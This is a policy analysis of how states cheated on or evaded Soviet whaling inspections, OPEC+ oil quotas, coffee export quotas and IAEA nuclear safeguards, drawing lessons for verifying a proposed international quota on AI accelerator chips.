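The largest Soviet violations stopped in 1972, when observers arrived. Catches just before then suggest that the scarcity of whales was not the main reason, though it might have forced the fleets to cut back anyway. Over the last four Antarctic seasons without observers, the Soviet catch fell only from 2,674 units to 2,134, while the quota was below 1,000 units a year. Kills of sperm whales, which were not included in these units, doubled to more than 11,000.

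Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the observers, because the rules changed at about the same time. The Commission replaced blue whale units with separate limits for each species, and North Pacific states received national quotas in 1971. A shorter minimum length for sperm whales also legalized many catches that would previously have been violations. In 1967, undersized whales had made up 72% and 86% of the catch of two Soviet fleets in the North Pacific.

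For 1973 and 1974, the official Soviet figures for sperm whales in the North Pacific match the internal ones exactly. The fleets may have become honest, or they may have started falsifying their records at an earlier stage. When no foreign observer was on board, a crew could record its true catch and leave someone else to falsify the figures later. But a crew that wanted to hide a whale from an observer had to leave it out of the first record, so the omission would not be visible in any archive.

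### Japanese observers on Soviet ships

In 2009 Yuri Mikhalev, a former biologist on the Soviet fleets, and two colleagues described this kind of falsification to the Commission's scientists. Their evidence concerned minke whales that the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet caught after 1972, with Japanese observers on board. According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, the crew might kill three minkes and report two larger ones, because the ministry still set production targets that the fleet could not easily meet within its quota. Whalers called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also had "air whales", which existed only on paper and helped reconcile the figures.

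Some observers had reason to overlook violations because they came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from Soviet ships at the time. When illegal whales were about to arrive, officers sometimes invited the observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka. Even an honest observer could miss violations, because one person cannot watch a deck 24 hours a day. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

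Mikhalev's evidence covers a single fleet, although he and his colleagues thought other fleets had probably done the same. In *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a response to his paper, Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues proposed checking whether enough records survive to measure the problem. They blamed the bilateral agreements under which states exchanged observers, because these had Japan and the Soviet Union inspecting each other when both had an interest in the whaling. A Japanese observer who reported a Soviet violation might have interrupted his own country's meat supply and encouraged Soviet observers to be stricter on Japanese ships.

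Foreign observers are therefore not necessarily independent. American inspectors at a Taiwanese fab would have a similar conflict of interest, while Chinese inspectors would not.

Observers with no stake in the industry had to depend on the whalers to tell them where to go. The United States, which had given up commercial whaling, sent two observers to Japan's coastal whaling stations from 1976 to 1986. Both were trained biologists who spoke fluent Japanese and wanted to find violations. Their supervisor, whose account Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, said that whalers lied to them about when catches would arrive and sent them to the wrong station, hundreds of miles away. They were lucky to see half of the landings in a season.

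Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, told Science that whaling today is "quite a different story", because whalers now hunt for meat rather than oil and have less reason to deceive. If he is right, better behaviour in modern whaling is weak evidence of how well inspection would work in an industry where the gains from cheating are large.

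## State cheating under oil and coffee quotas

The Soviet Union owned its whaling fleets and employed the inspectors on board. Many governments that agree on oil quotas also own the companies that pump the oil, but they use no inspectors. Outsiders can still estimate each country's output, because most of the oil has to travel by tanker or pass through a refinery. These estimates provide decades of monthly figures on how far states exceed quotas they set for themselves.

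### How oil exporters set quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 but set no formal quotas until 1982. The political scientist Jeff Colgan explains in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that its members could not limit production at first because they did not control it. Members gained control in the 1970s, when Algeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and others nationalised their oil industries. Each member sends a delegate, usually its oil minister, to regular meetings. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

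OPEC+ adds Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers to OPEC. It had 21 members in late November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). Each member's quota is normally its baseline, an agreed figure for how much it can produce, minus its share of a collective cut. Seven members (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) coordinate further voluntary changes, according to the Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

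When the producer is a state company, the same government negotiates the quota, runs the firm that is supposed to obey it and reports the firm's output. Regulatory capture hardly applies, because there is no private firm to capture the regulator. Because the government owns the whole firm, its share of the profit in the state's condition for tolerating violations is 100%.

That profit can matter a great deal. Crude exports provide about 90% of Iraq's revenues, according to Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026), and regional war cut those exports by nine-tenths between February and April 2026. At late November's price of about $91 a barrel, an extra 100,000 barrels a day would earn Iraq $3.3 billion a year.

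### Above quota in most months

Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with monthly production estimates from the US government's energy statisticians. He distrusted OPEC's own data because members supply the figures and have a reason to hide overproduction.

From 1982 to 2009, OPEC's nine principal members, excluding Iraq, which had no quota after March 1998, together exceeded their quotas in 96% of months. Individually, they ranged from Iran, which exceeded its quota in 72% of months, to Algeria, which did so in every month. Even Saudi Arabia, which some economists credit with holding back supply on its own, exceeded its quota in 82% of months.

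On average, the nine members exceeded their quotas by 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's entire output in 2009. Colgan notes that another researcher, using ostensibly the same data for a different period, found an average of only 4%, so the frequency of the cheating is better established than its size. When members stayed within their quotas, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

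Quotas may limit production even when countries often cheat. A country that exceeds its quota by 10% might have pumped 30% more without one. Colgan therefore ran three other tests. In one, he compared countries' production growth in the five years before and after they joined OPEC, and found almost the same rate in both periods. In another, he found that changes in the nine members' quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly variation in their output.

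Colgan's last test compared the depletion rates of 42 oil-producing states from 1980 onwards, meaning the share of proven reserves that each pumped in a year. OPEC members used up their oil more slowly than other states, but the difference shrank by about four-fifths, and was no longer statistically significant, once Colgan allowed for other factors such as oil reserves per person and the risk to investors. A country with a lot of oil and few people has less need to pump it quickly, whether or not it belongs to OPEC.

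Colgan concludes that OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those". He cites Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that states tend to design agreements that require little of them.

### Levi's objections

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this went too far. In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, Levi points out that countries may join OPEC just as their oil industries are taking off. If their production would have accelerated outside OPEC, steady growth after joining would be a sign of restraint. He also notes that ministers can set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them, a possibility Colgan accepts.

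Levi found the comparison of depletion rates more interesting but still doubted the conclusion. A government that has decided to limit its oil industry has less need to attract investors, so OPEC membership might itself lead to a poor investment climate. If so, Colgan removed part of OPEC's effect from his results when he adjusted for investment risk.

The two also disagreed about statistical significance. Political scientists usually want at least 90% confidence before they report an effect. By Levi's reading, Colgan's figures give about 75% confidence that membership does restrain output, which a policymaker should not ignore. (Levi adds that this is weaker than it sounds, since 50% would mean having no idea.)

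Levi and Colgan continued the argument in *Does OPEC Matter?*. Colgan replied that leaders in Nigeria, Venezuela, Iraq and elsewhere have repeatedly said they want to produce more, and that their budgets give them good reason to want this. He also calculated that if the statistically insignificant effect were real, OPEC would be holding back 1.6 million barrels a day, less than 2% of the world market, which would raise prices by a few percent at most in the long run. Levi answered that an average over decades could hide much stronger restraint in some years, and that poor members pumping all they can is not evidence of what rich members do.

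Levi is right that failing to detect an effect does not show there is none. But he does not dispute that members routinely broke their quotas, which is the point most relevant to host-state complicity.

The dispute also helps define success for a chip quota. Suppose the world's fabs make 100 units of accelerators and would make 200 without an agreement. If the quota is 105 and the fabs exceed it by 10%, they make about 116. The agreement would have prevented most of the growth even if every host state had cheated.

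Negotiators could set a quota lower to allow for the cheating they expect. This can work for oil, because the price depends on total supply. It would be much less reassuring for AI chips if one state made the whole surplus and used it for its own military.

### Two figures for every country

OPEC publishes two sets of production figures each month, one reported by its members and one compiled from outside estimates, which it calls secondary sources. It uses the second set to judge whether members have complied with their quotas. Argus Media, a company that reports energy prices, is one of these sources. Such estimators can track tankers and pipeline flows without the producing country's permission.

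The secondary sources are less independent than this suggests, because OPEC+ decides whose estimates to use. In 2022 it dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly oil-importing countries. The choice of sources can determine which countries count as violators. At one point, OPEC's secondary sources estimated that Iraq and the United Arab Emirates were producing close to their quotas, while the IEA estimated that both were producing significantly more.

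In October 2026, Saudi Arabia declared more oil production than secondary sources estimated, although a member that exceeds its quota would normally want to declare too little. It told OPEC that it had produced 10.563 million barrels a day, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ oil output in October nears pre-Iran war rate* (2026), while the secondary-source figure was 9.19 million, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in October* (2026). The gap, the largest that month, had grown from about 0.4 million barrels a day in September to 1.4 million.

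This does not prove that Saudi Arabia misreported its output. *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*, by the oil analyst Rory Johnston, distinguishes the production Saudi Arabia declares from the oil it supplies to the market. The two can differ because a country can store oil it pumps, and the war with Iran had disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

Iraq reportedly declared 4.888 million barrels a day for the same month, but this figure is less well documented than the others. Its quota was 4.431 million, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iraq formally asks OPEC for 6 Mln bpd quota*. The table compares three large producers, using Russian and Saudi targets from Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026).

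| Millions of barrels a day, October 2026 | Target | Secondary sources | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | about 10.5 | 9.19 | 10.563 |
| Russia | about 9.9 | 8.668 | – |
| Iraq | 4.431 | 4.49 | 4.888 (reported) |

Iraq therefore exceeded its quota by about 1% according to the secondary sources and by 10% according to its own reported figure. Kennedy's *Iraq's Oil Production "Soars to 2019 High"* (2026) gives a further estimate of 4.6 million barrels a day, which would make the excess about 4%. If the reported declaration is correct, Iraq itself supplied the highest of these figures, probably because OPEC+ had also begun to measure how much each member could produce.

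### Promises to compensate

OPEC+ does not fine members that exceed their quotas. They are supposed to make up for the excess by producing less than their target in later months. Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia all submitted compensation plans in 2024.

These plans had mixed results. In May 2025 the group was still urging overproducers to honour their pledges, and Argus Media named Kazakhstan and Iraq as the most persistent offenders. By November, Iraq was keeping its promise and producing 170,000 barrels a day less than its target, according to Argus Media. Kazakhstan had not started to keep its own, and produced 1.73 million barrels a day, 170,000 (about 11%) above its target.

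Russia produced about 1.2 million barrels a day less than its target in October 2026. War and sanctions are a more likely explanation for this apparent compliance than restraint. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russian refineries, and Reuters suggests that a lull in these attacks may have helped Russian output rise that month. A shortfall like this is weak evidence that a government would obey a quota it was able to break.

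Compensation is a weak penalty even when a member fully offsets its excess production. A country that sells extra oil this year and less next year gets the income sooner, and may earn more overall if prices fall in between. The same rule would be weaker still for AI chips. A state that made 100,000 extra accelerators this year and 100,000 fewer next year could use the extra chips for a year and would keep whatever it produced with them, such as a trained AI model.

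### Kazakhstan and its foreign companies

Kazakhstan's government has defended its overproduction by saying that it does not control the country's largest oil fields. Foreign-led consortia run them. Chevron, an American company, leads the consortium at Tengiz, the field behind Kazakhstan's production increase in November 2025.

This defence has some merit. The companies have long contracts and have spent billions of dollars expanding the fields, so a government that ordered them to cut output could face an expensive legal case. In Chayes and Chayes's terms, Kazakhstan may lack the capacity to do what it promised.

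But Kazakhstan knew who ran the fields when it accepted its target. It also collects taxes on the extra oil, and its state oil company owns part of the Tengiz venture, so the government has had little reason to find out how far its powers extend. Its excuse is easier to believe for a sudden overrun at one field than for an excess that has continued since the start of 2024.

A state that hosts a foreign chipmaker's fab could make the same excuse. The United States, for example, could say that TSMC decides how many wafers its Arizona plant makes. The US government has ample legal power over the plant, so its excuse would be weaker than Kazakhstan's, but a smaller host that had promised a company freedom to expand might use it. Parties to a chip quota could prevent this by requiring each host state to write the limit into its fabs' licences and subsidy contracts before the agreement took effect.

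### The capacity audit

Baselines have caused some of the worst disputes in OPEC+, because a country with a higher baseline gets a larger quota. In May 2025 the group asked its secretariat to find a way to measure each member's maximum sustainable production capacity, from which it would calculate quotas for 2027. It had earlier planned to use three outside assessors, according to S&P Global (2025). OPEC announced on November 30, 2025, that the members had approved the secretariat's method.

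An American consulting firm would assess every member except Russia, Venezuela and Iran. A non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran would have no auditor, and its capacity would be set at its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by the secondary sources. The secretariat had named neither firm when Argus Media reported these arrangements.

Argus Media says the three countries are under sanctions, which would make it difficult for an American firm to work there. The exceptions are therefore not evidence that the three governments refused an audit. A chip agreement would face a similar problem in China, where an American firm would need permission from both the American and Chinese governments to examine a chipmaker under American export controls.

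The special rule for Iran probably underestimates its capacity, because the United States and Israel had been at war with it since February, and wartime output is a poor guide to peacetime capacity. The rule also illustrates a general problem with using recent production as a baseline, since a country able to pump more during the chosen months would gain a larger quota.

### Building capacity to bargain

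*On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) considers how a member can build production capacity to bargain for a larger quota, which is a problem for a baseline that depends on capacity.

Suppose two countries can each produce 5 million barrels a day, and they agree to produce 8 million between them, divided in proportion to capacity. Each receives a quota of 4 million. If one of them builds another million barrels of capacity, its quota rises to 8 × 6/11, or about 4.36 million, and the other's falls to 3.64 million. The other country then has a reason to build as well. If it adds the same amount, both quotas return to 4 million, but each country now has 2 million barrels of idle capacity instead of 1 million. The spending has gained neither country a larger quota, but it lets both cheat on a larger scale.

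If negotiators were about to divide a chip quota by capacity, a state might keep old production lines open or speed up construction it had already planned, although idle fabs would be an extremely expensive way to bargain for a larger share. A badly chosen baseline would therefore encourage spare capacity, which makes it easier to break out of an agreement.

Declaring more capacity is much easier than building it, which helps explain the 4.888 million barrels a day that Iraq reported for October. In September 2026 it formally asked for a baseline of 6 million, while the consultants' preliminary assessment was 4.9 million. If Iraq had really pumped 4.888 million, it would have been running at almost 100% of its supposed maximum, which would suggest that the assessment was too low.

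Overstating output would also have been fairly safe, because OPEC+ judges compliance by secondary sources' estimates. Iraq could declare a number that supported its claim to a larger quota while the group continued to treat it as only slightly over its current one. This doesn't prove that Iraq inflated the figure, and oil stored or used at home might account for some of the gap.

Iraq's quota equalled about 90% of its assessed capacity. By late November, Iraq was seeking an assessed capacity of 5.9 million barrels a day. If the group applied the same percentage to that figure, the quota would rise by about 900,000 barrels a day. At $91 a barrel, the increase would be worth roughly $30 billion a year if Iraq could pump the oil and the extra supply did not lower the price.

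A chip quota would tempt states to exaggerate their fabs' output while negotiators were setting baselines, and to understate it once the quota was in force. An inspector who looked only for hidden production would miss the exaggeration.

### The dispute over 2027

The audit had not settled the argument over baselines when the UAE left the group on May 1, 2026, after years of seeking a larger quota. Angola had left in 2024 over its quota (Gulf Times, *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash*, 2026). In June the remaining members called for the assessment to go ahead, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*.

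By late November, Iraq had rejected its preliminary result of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and Kazakhstan had disputed its own. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that OPEC+ had meant to use the findings at its November 29 meeting, but Iraq held them up. Saudi Arabia had already rejected Iraq's request for a higher quota. A senior Iraqi official told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership and would no longer hold back its plans to expand production.

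Iraq's oil ministry denied that Iraq intended to leave OPEC and called its position on the audit "purely technical" (Ya Libnan, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters*, 2026). It also denied any dispute with Saudi Arabia (Lee, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*, 2026). The denials may be part of the bargaining too, since Iraq gains leverage from other members' fear that it might leave, and would lose that leverage if it left.

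As of early December, OPEC+ has not published quotas for 2027. Delegates say the existing targets will continue through the first quarter. Some members will continue talks with the consultants until the end of March, and the group plans to set later targets at its next meeting in June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, notes that the group's November statement did not even formally extend the old targets. He considers Iraq's demand unreasonably high.

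The consultants gave OPEC+ an outside assessment of what most members could produce, which it had lacked. But because the group decides by consensus, a country that disliked its assessment could delay the use of everyone's. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft AI agreement would let either country do the same.

### Coffee quotas and export stamps

Importing countries helped to enforce coffee export quotas. They belonged to the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 and its successors alongside the exporters. The United States, the largest buyer, supported the quotas for much of this period even though they raised the price of coffee, because it feared that a price collapse would cause political unrest in Latin America.

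The International Coffee Organization, which administered the agreement, issued each exporting country with stamps matching its quota. Exporters attached the stamps to a certificate of origin that travelled with the coffee. Customs officers in importing member countries checked the certificates before letting the coffee in, then sent them to the organisation, which used them to count each country's exports. A government that had used up its stamps could not sell more coffee in these markets by falsifying its own records, because a foreign official would see that the stamps were missing.

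The coffee agreement's weak point was trade with non-members. Sales to these countries did not count towards the quotas, so exporters sold them their surplus, often much more cheaply. Some traders then used false papers to move this "tourist coffee", as the industry called it, into member countries. The discounts also angered American buyers, who were paying more for the same beans. Members could not agree on how to reform the system, and the quotas lapsed in July 1989.

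Foreign customs officers were better placed to enforce coffee quotas than the Brazilian or Colombian government because they had no reason to protect those countries' exporters. But they enforced the quotas only because their own governments wanted the quotas to succeed, whereas oil importers generally want OPEC's quotas to fail. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the United States had pressed Iraq and Venezuela to leave OPEC, although Iraq denies that any country did so.

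Stamps might work fairly well for accelerators made in Taiwan, since most buyers are abroad. If the United States wanted to enforce a chip quota, its customs officers could refuse accelerators without a valid record. The obvious loophole would be sales to countries outside the agreement, where companies could rent out the chips' computing power over the internet without shipping the chips anywhere.

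The larger gap in customs checks is that they miss chips that never cross a border. The coffee agreement limited exports and left countries free to grow, store and drink as much as they liked. A Chinese fab could make accelerators for Chinese data centres, and an Arizona fab could supply American ones, without the chips passing through foreign customs. These are also the chips a government would most want for its own military or AI developers.

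### Why chips are harder to count

Oil is unusually easy to measure from outside because it is bulky, most of it travels by ship or pipeline, and almost all of it goes to refineries that also keep records. Even so, the two outside estimates of Iraq's output in October 2026 differed by about 2%, and the lower one exceeded the quota by less than that. Outside estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity are far less precise. A large surplus of accelerators could also leave a factory by air, and its buyer would not need to send it anywhere as visible as a refinery.

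OPEC's quotas exist to support the oil price, so its members can tolerate some cheating as long as the price stays high enough. A state that had accepted a chip quota because it feared dangerous AI might react much more strongly to a violation, especially by a rival. That could make other states more reluctant to cheat, but it could also make them hide their cheating better than oil producers do.

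OPEC+ has no neutral inspectorate with the right to enter a member's oilfields and rule that it has cheated. The secondary sources can estimate production but cannot act on what they find, and the consultants' task was to assess capacity, not to investigate violations. Oil quotas are therefore good evidence of how states behave when they supervise themselves, but they provide no direct evidence of how much an international inspectorate would restrain them.

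## Nuclear safeguards and the accounts that states keep

Unlike OPEC+, the IAEA has for more than fifty years been able to send inspectors into the plants it monitors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the agency check that their civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Each state keeps the accounts for the plants on its territory, many of which it also owns, and the agency's inspectors check those accounts.

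Nuclear safeguards allow a country to enrich as much uranium as it likes if it reports the material and keeps it out of weapons. Inspectors therefore look for material that is missing or unreported. A chip quota would also depend on an honest count, but it would cap production, so even fully reported chips would break the rules once they passed the ceiling.

### From the plant's records to the IAEA's conclusion

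A nuclear plant is divided into areas, and the operator measures the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one, recording what it receives, ships and throws away. Usually once a year, it also counts and measures the material still in each area. The national authority collects these records and sends the IAEA reports of each change in the stock, with a list of what the operator found in the count.

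The table shows one year at an invented plant that handles highly enriched uranium. The figures are for uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need.

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 240 |
| Received | + 400 |
| Shipped | − 385 |
| Measured waste | − 2 |
| Stock at the end of the year, according to the books | 253 |
| Stock at the end of the year, as measured | 250 |
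| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The missing 3 kilograms could be theft or measurement error. If the plant's measurements have a combined standard deviation of 2 kilograms and nothing had been stolen, the accounts would balance to within 4 kilograms about 95% of the time, so a gap of 3 kilograms is not suspicious. The gap is also well below the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kilograms.

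Large plants are much harder to check. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements had a standard deviation of 0.5%, one standard deviation would be 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs. The operator could count the stock more often or divide the plant into smaller areas, but both cost money.

A balance also proves little if the records are false. Suppose the measured stock of 250 kilograms is meant to be in 100 containers of 2.5 kilograms each. The operator empties ten of them, removing enough for a bomb, but reports them as full. The table would look the same. Inspectors therefore measure some of the containers themselves. If they choose 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. If the operator had emptied only one container, the chance would be 20%. If the operator knew in advance which 20 the inspectors would choose,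 it would empty others.

The operator could instead record the missing 25 kilograms as a shipment. If the supposed buyer is abroad, another country's records will show that nothing arrived. But if the buyer is a second plant under the same government, both sets of records can be falsified to match.

After measuring the material in a container, inspectors can seal the container and leave cameras in the storeroom. As long as the seal is intact and the cameras keep working, the inspectors don't need to measure the material again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, the inspectors have to take new measurements.

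At the end, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. The work is simpler at most reactors, where inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, much as chip inspectors could count finished accelerators.

### Why states keep the accounts

The rules come from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for NPT safeguards agreements, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Paragraph 7 requires each state to run a system to account for and control nuclear material, known as an SSAC. The agency must verify the SSAC's findings, partly through independent measurements and observations. It must also take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Under a later paragraph, it must make full use of the state's records and avoid repeating work unnecessarily.

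Countries with large nuclear industries but no weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, had pushed for limits on inspection. They feared that inspectors would slow their plants and leak trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-armed states did not have to admit any inspectors. The model agreement addresses most of these fears. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a state can insist that they read sensitive designs on its own premises. A state can also reject any individual inspector, although the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors may intervene if repeated refusals impede inspections. TSMC and the Taiwanese government would probably ask for similar protections.

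The model also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, but need not reveal classified details. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for military chips. If they got one, inspectors would have the least access to military accelerators, which a state has the most reason to make in secret.

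Relying on national accounts saves the agency a lot of work. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, describes how the agency adjusted its inspections to the quality of each state's system of accounting and control (SSAC). Most SSACs checked only that operators were able to keep proper accounts. Where a state also verified the accounts continuously, the agency would count the stock less often and accept a higher threshold for the amount it had to be able to detect. If the state's work fell short, the agency could return to full inspections. According to the article, nobody had yet quantified how much a stricter SSAC improved the agency's own conclusions.

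### Technical skill and independence

The IAEA judged an SSAC mainly by its results: whether reports arrived promptly, how much material was unaccounted for, how precisely the plants measured their material, and whether the figures agreed with the IAEA's own. These are good tests of competence, which the Soviet whaling inspectors also had. But a skilled national agency whose government had ordered it to hide material could pass all of them, unless international inspectors happened to measure a container whose contents it had misreported.

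In November 1973, experts convened by the IAEA in Tokyo defined the purpose of a state's SSAC as preventing diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". This definition leaves out the state itself, and SSACs were never intended to stop a government from cheating. The equivalent system for chips would deal with firms that deceive their government, leaving international inspectors to deal with governments that tolerate or direct the violation.

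Rewarding technical effectiveness with fewer inspections is risky because the countries that earn the largest reductions have the best engineers, and so may also be the most capable of hiding something. The agency still takes some measurements of its own, which limits the risk. A chip agreement could limit it further by using a good national inspectorate's work to save time on routine checks while keeping the number of surprise measurements the same in every country.

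Many SSACs have also fallen short on competence. The article from the 1970s noted that their effectiveness could differ widely. In more recent annual statements on safeguards, the IAEA has said that some states have no proper authority for the work, and that others lack the legal powers, staff, technical skill or independence from plant operators. The agency can help with most of these problems through training and advice, but it does not require SSACs to meet the higher standard of independence from the government. Each SSAC is part of the state whose promises the agency is checking.

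### Iraq and the limits of correct accounts

Until 1991 the IAEA mainly checked that a state's declared material was where the state said it was (correctness). It did much less to find out whether the state had declared everything (completeness).

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

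No material balance could have revealed this. If the government hosting the hypothetical plant above also ran a secret plant on unreported uranium, the table would still show 3 kilograms unaccounted for. The government could get that uranium without much difficulty, because full safeguards under INFCIRC/153 do not cover mining or ore processing and begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

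In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, all the buildings at its nuclear sites, factories that make enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A few particles can show that someone handled plutonium or enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

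Without the protocol, the agency can still check the material a state has declared, but it has little basis for concluding that the state has no undeclared material. The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline to join. A chip agreement could avoid this by making the wider declarations and short-notice visits a condition of receiving a quota.

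### South Korea's undeclared experiments

Within months of joining the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted to experiments that it had failed to report for more than twenty years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes what inspectors found. Much of the work took place at the state-owned Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

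| Undeclared work | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–81 | The IAEA asked about it after finding published information |
| Separation of plutonium | 1982 | IAEA dust samples contained traces of it |
| Production of about 154 kg of uranium metal | 1980s | Partly through IAEA inspections in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | South Korea declared it after joining the Additional Protocol |

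The plutonium experiment shows how false entries can remain in a set of accounts. In 1981, scientists placed a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul for 82 days. In April and May 1982, they dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium that had formed. South Korea's May 31 report to the IAEA said the assembly was still in the reactor. The following year, South Korea reported it as discarded and said it had never been irradiated.

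The experiment took place in a building that the IAEA was already inspecting, but the agency found no trace of it until November 1997, when dust samples contained two particles with plutonium. Because the method was new, the agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any such work. Further samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea admitted to the experiment in March 2004, nearly 22 years after it took place.

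The IAEA had suspicions about the laser programme but no right to enter KAERI's laser centre. In December 2002 and April 2003 it asked to visit, and South Korea refused both times. The Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004. In March, South Korea let inspectors into the centre but would not let them take samples, and it still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. In August, just as it was submitting its first declaration under the protocol, it admitted that the scientists had enriched uranium.

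Even then the declaration left out some of the work on uranium metal. South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. The records it provided matched what it now declared, but the agency could no longer confirm how much metal the laboratories had made. An inspectorate would be in a similar position if it arrived years after a fab had made extra chips and the fab had since replaced its machines.

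South Korea told the IAEA that its government had not known about or authorised any of the experiments. It said that the laser work had involved about 14 scientists and that only KAERI's president had approved it. The agency was still investigating this when it reported in November 2004. The refused visits do not prove that the government knew, since the agency had no legal right to them and a government might refuse simply to protect its laser technology. But KAERI was a state institute, so its president was hardly an outsider. At the very least, the government had done little to find out what its scientists were doing.

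South Korea's national safeguards office, the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, was part of KAERI, so the people who checked the institute's accounts worked for the institute. This made it easier not to know about the experiments. South Korea moved the job to a separate agency in late 2004, and in 2006 it set up the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, which still does this work. The change removed the conflict of interest with KAERI but did not make the inspectors independent of the government, so it would help against a rogue institute but not against a government that wanted the experiments.

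On November 26, 2004, the Board called South Korea's failure to report the work a serious concern, but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. It noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The laser work produced 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to an average of about 10% uranium-235. A bomb would have needed over a million times as much. The reactor experiment produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium.

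There was also a practical argument for leniency. South Korea had declared the laser work itself and was now cooperating. If the Board had punished it severely, other states joining the protocol would have had a reason to leave past violations out of their first declarations. But South Korea suffered little beyond embarrassment for years of false reports and refused visits, so the penalty for exposure, as the economic model defines it, was low. A chip agreement could offer an amnesty for violations that a state reports before a fixed date and keep the full penalty for any that inspectors find later.

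### Euratom and ABACC

Two regional bodies operate between the national and global levels of inspection. Euratom, founded in 1957, covers the member states of the European Union. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and answer to no single government. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can put the plant under outside management for up to four months or take away its nuclear material.

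The IAEA chose to carry out its own inspections rather than rely on Euratom's findings because, as it put it in the 1970s, it alone is responsible for detecting diversion and cannot transfer that responsibility. Since 1992 the two have shared much of the work. They inspect plants together, use some of the same instruments, and try not to send two inspectors where one is enough. To reach its own conclusion rather than repeat Euratom's, the IAEA needs to be sure that nobody has tampered with the shared instruments, and it has to be able to examine the data itself.

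Euratom is useful against a complicit state because a German government that wanted to hide something would have to persuade Commission officials from other countries as well as its own officials. It is less useful if all the governments in a region want the same thing. The main chipmaking states (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) also share no authority like the European Commission that could send inspectors into their fabs or overrule their ministries.

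ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, needs less integration. Brazil and Argentina had each developed uranium enrichment in secret before they created the agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two governments, ABACC and the IAEA also signed an agreement under which the IAEA uses ABACC's work but draws its own conclusions.

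Mutual inspection works best when each side suspects the other, as Brazil and Argentina did at first. It could work less well as the two countries become friendlier. Their joint inspectorate, ABACC, borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' own nuclear organisations, to which they later return. Both governments want to protect their enrichment technology from outsiders, and both long declined to join the Additional Protocol. The Japanese observers on Soviet whaling ships had a similar conflict of interest. In Brazil and Argentina, the IAEA's presence reduces the risk because the agency has no enrichment industry to protect.

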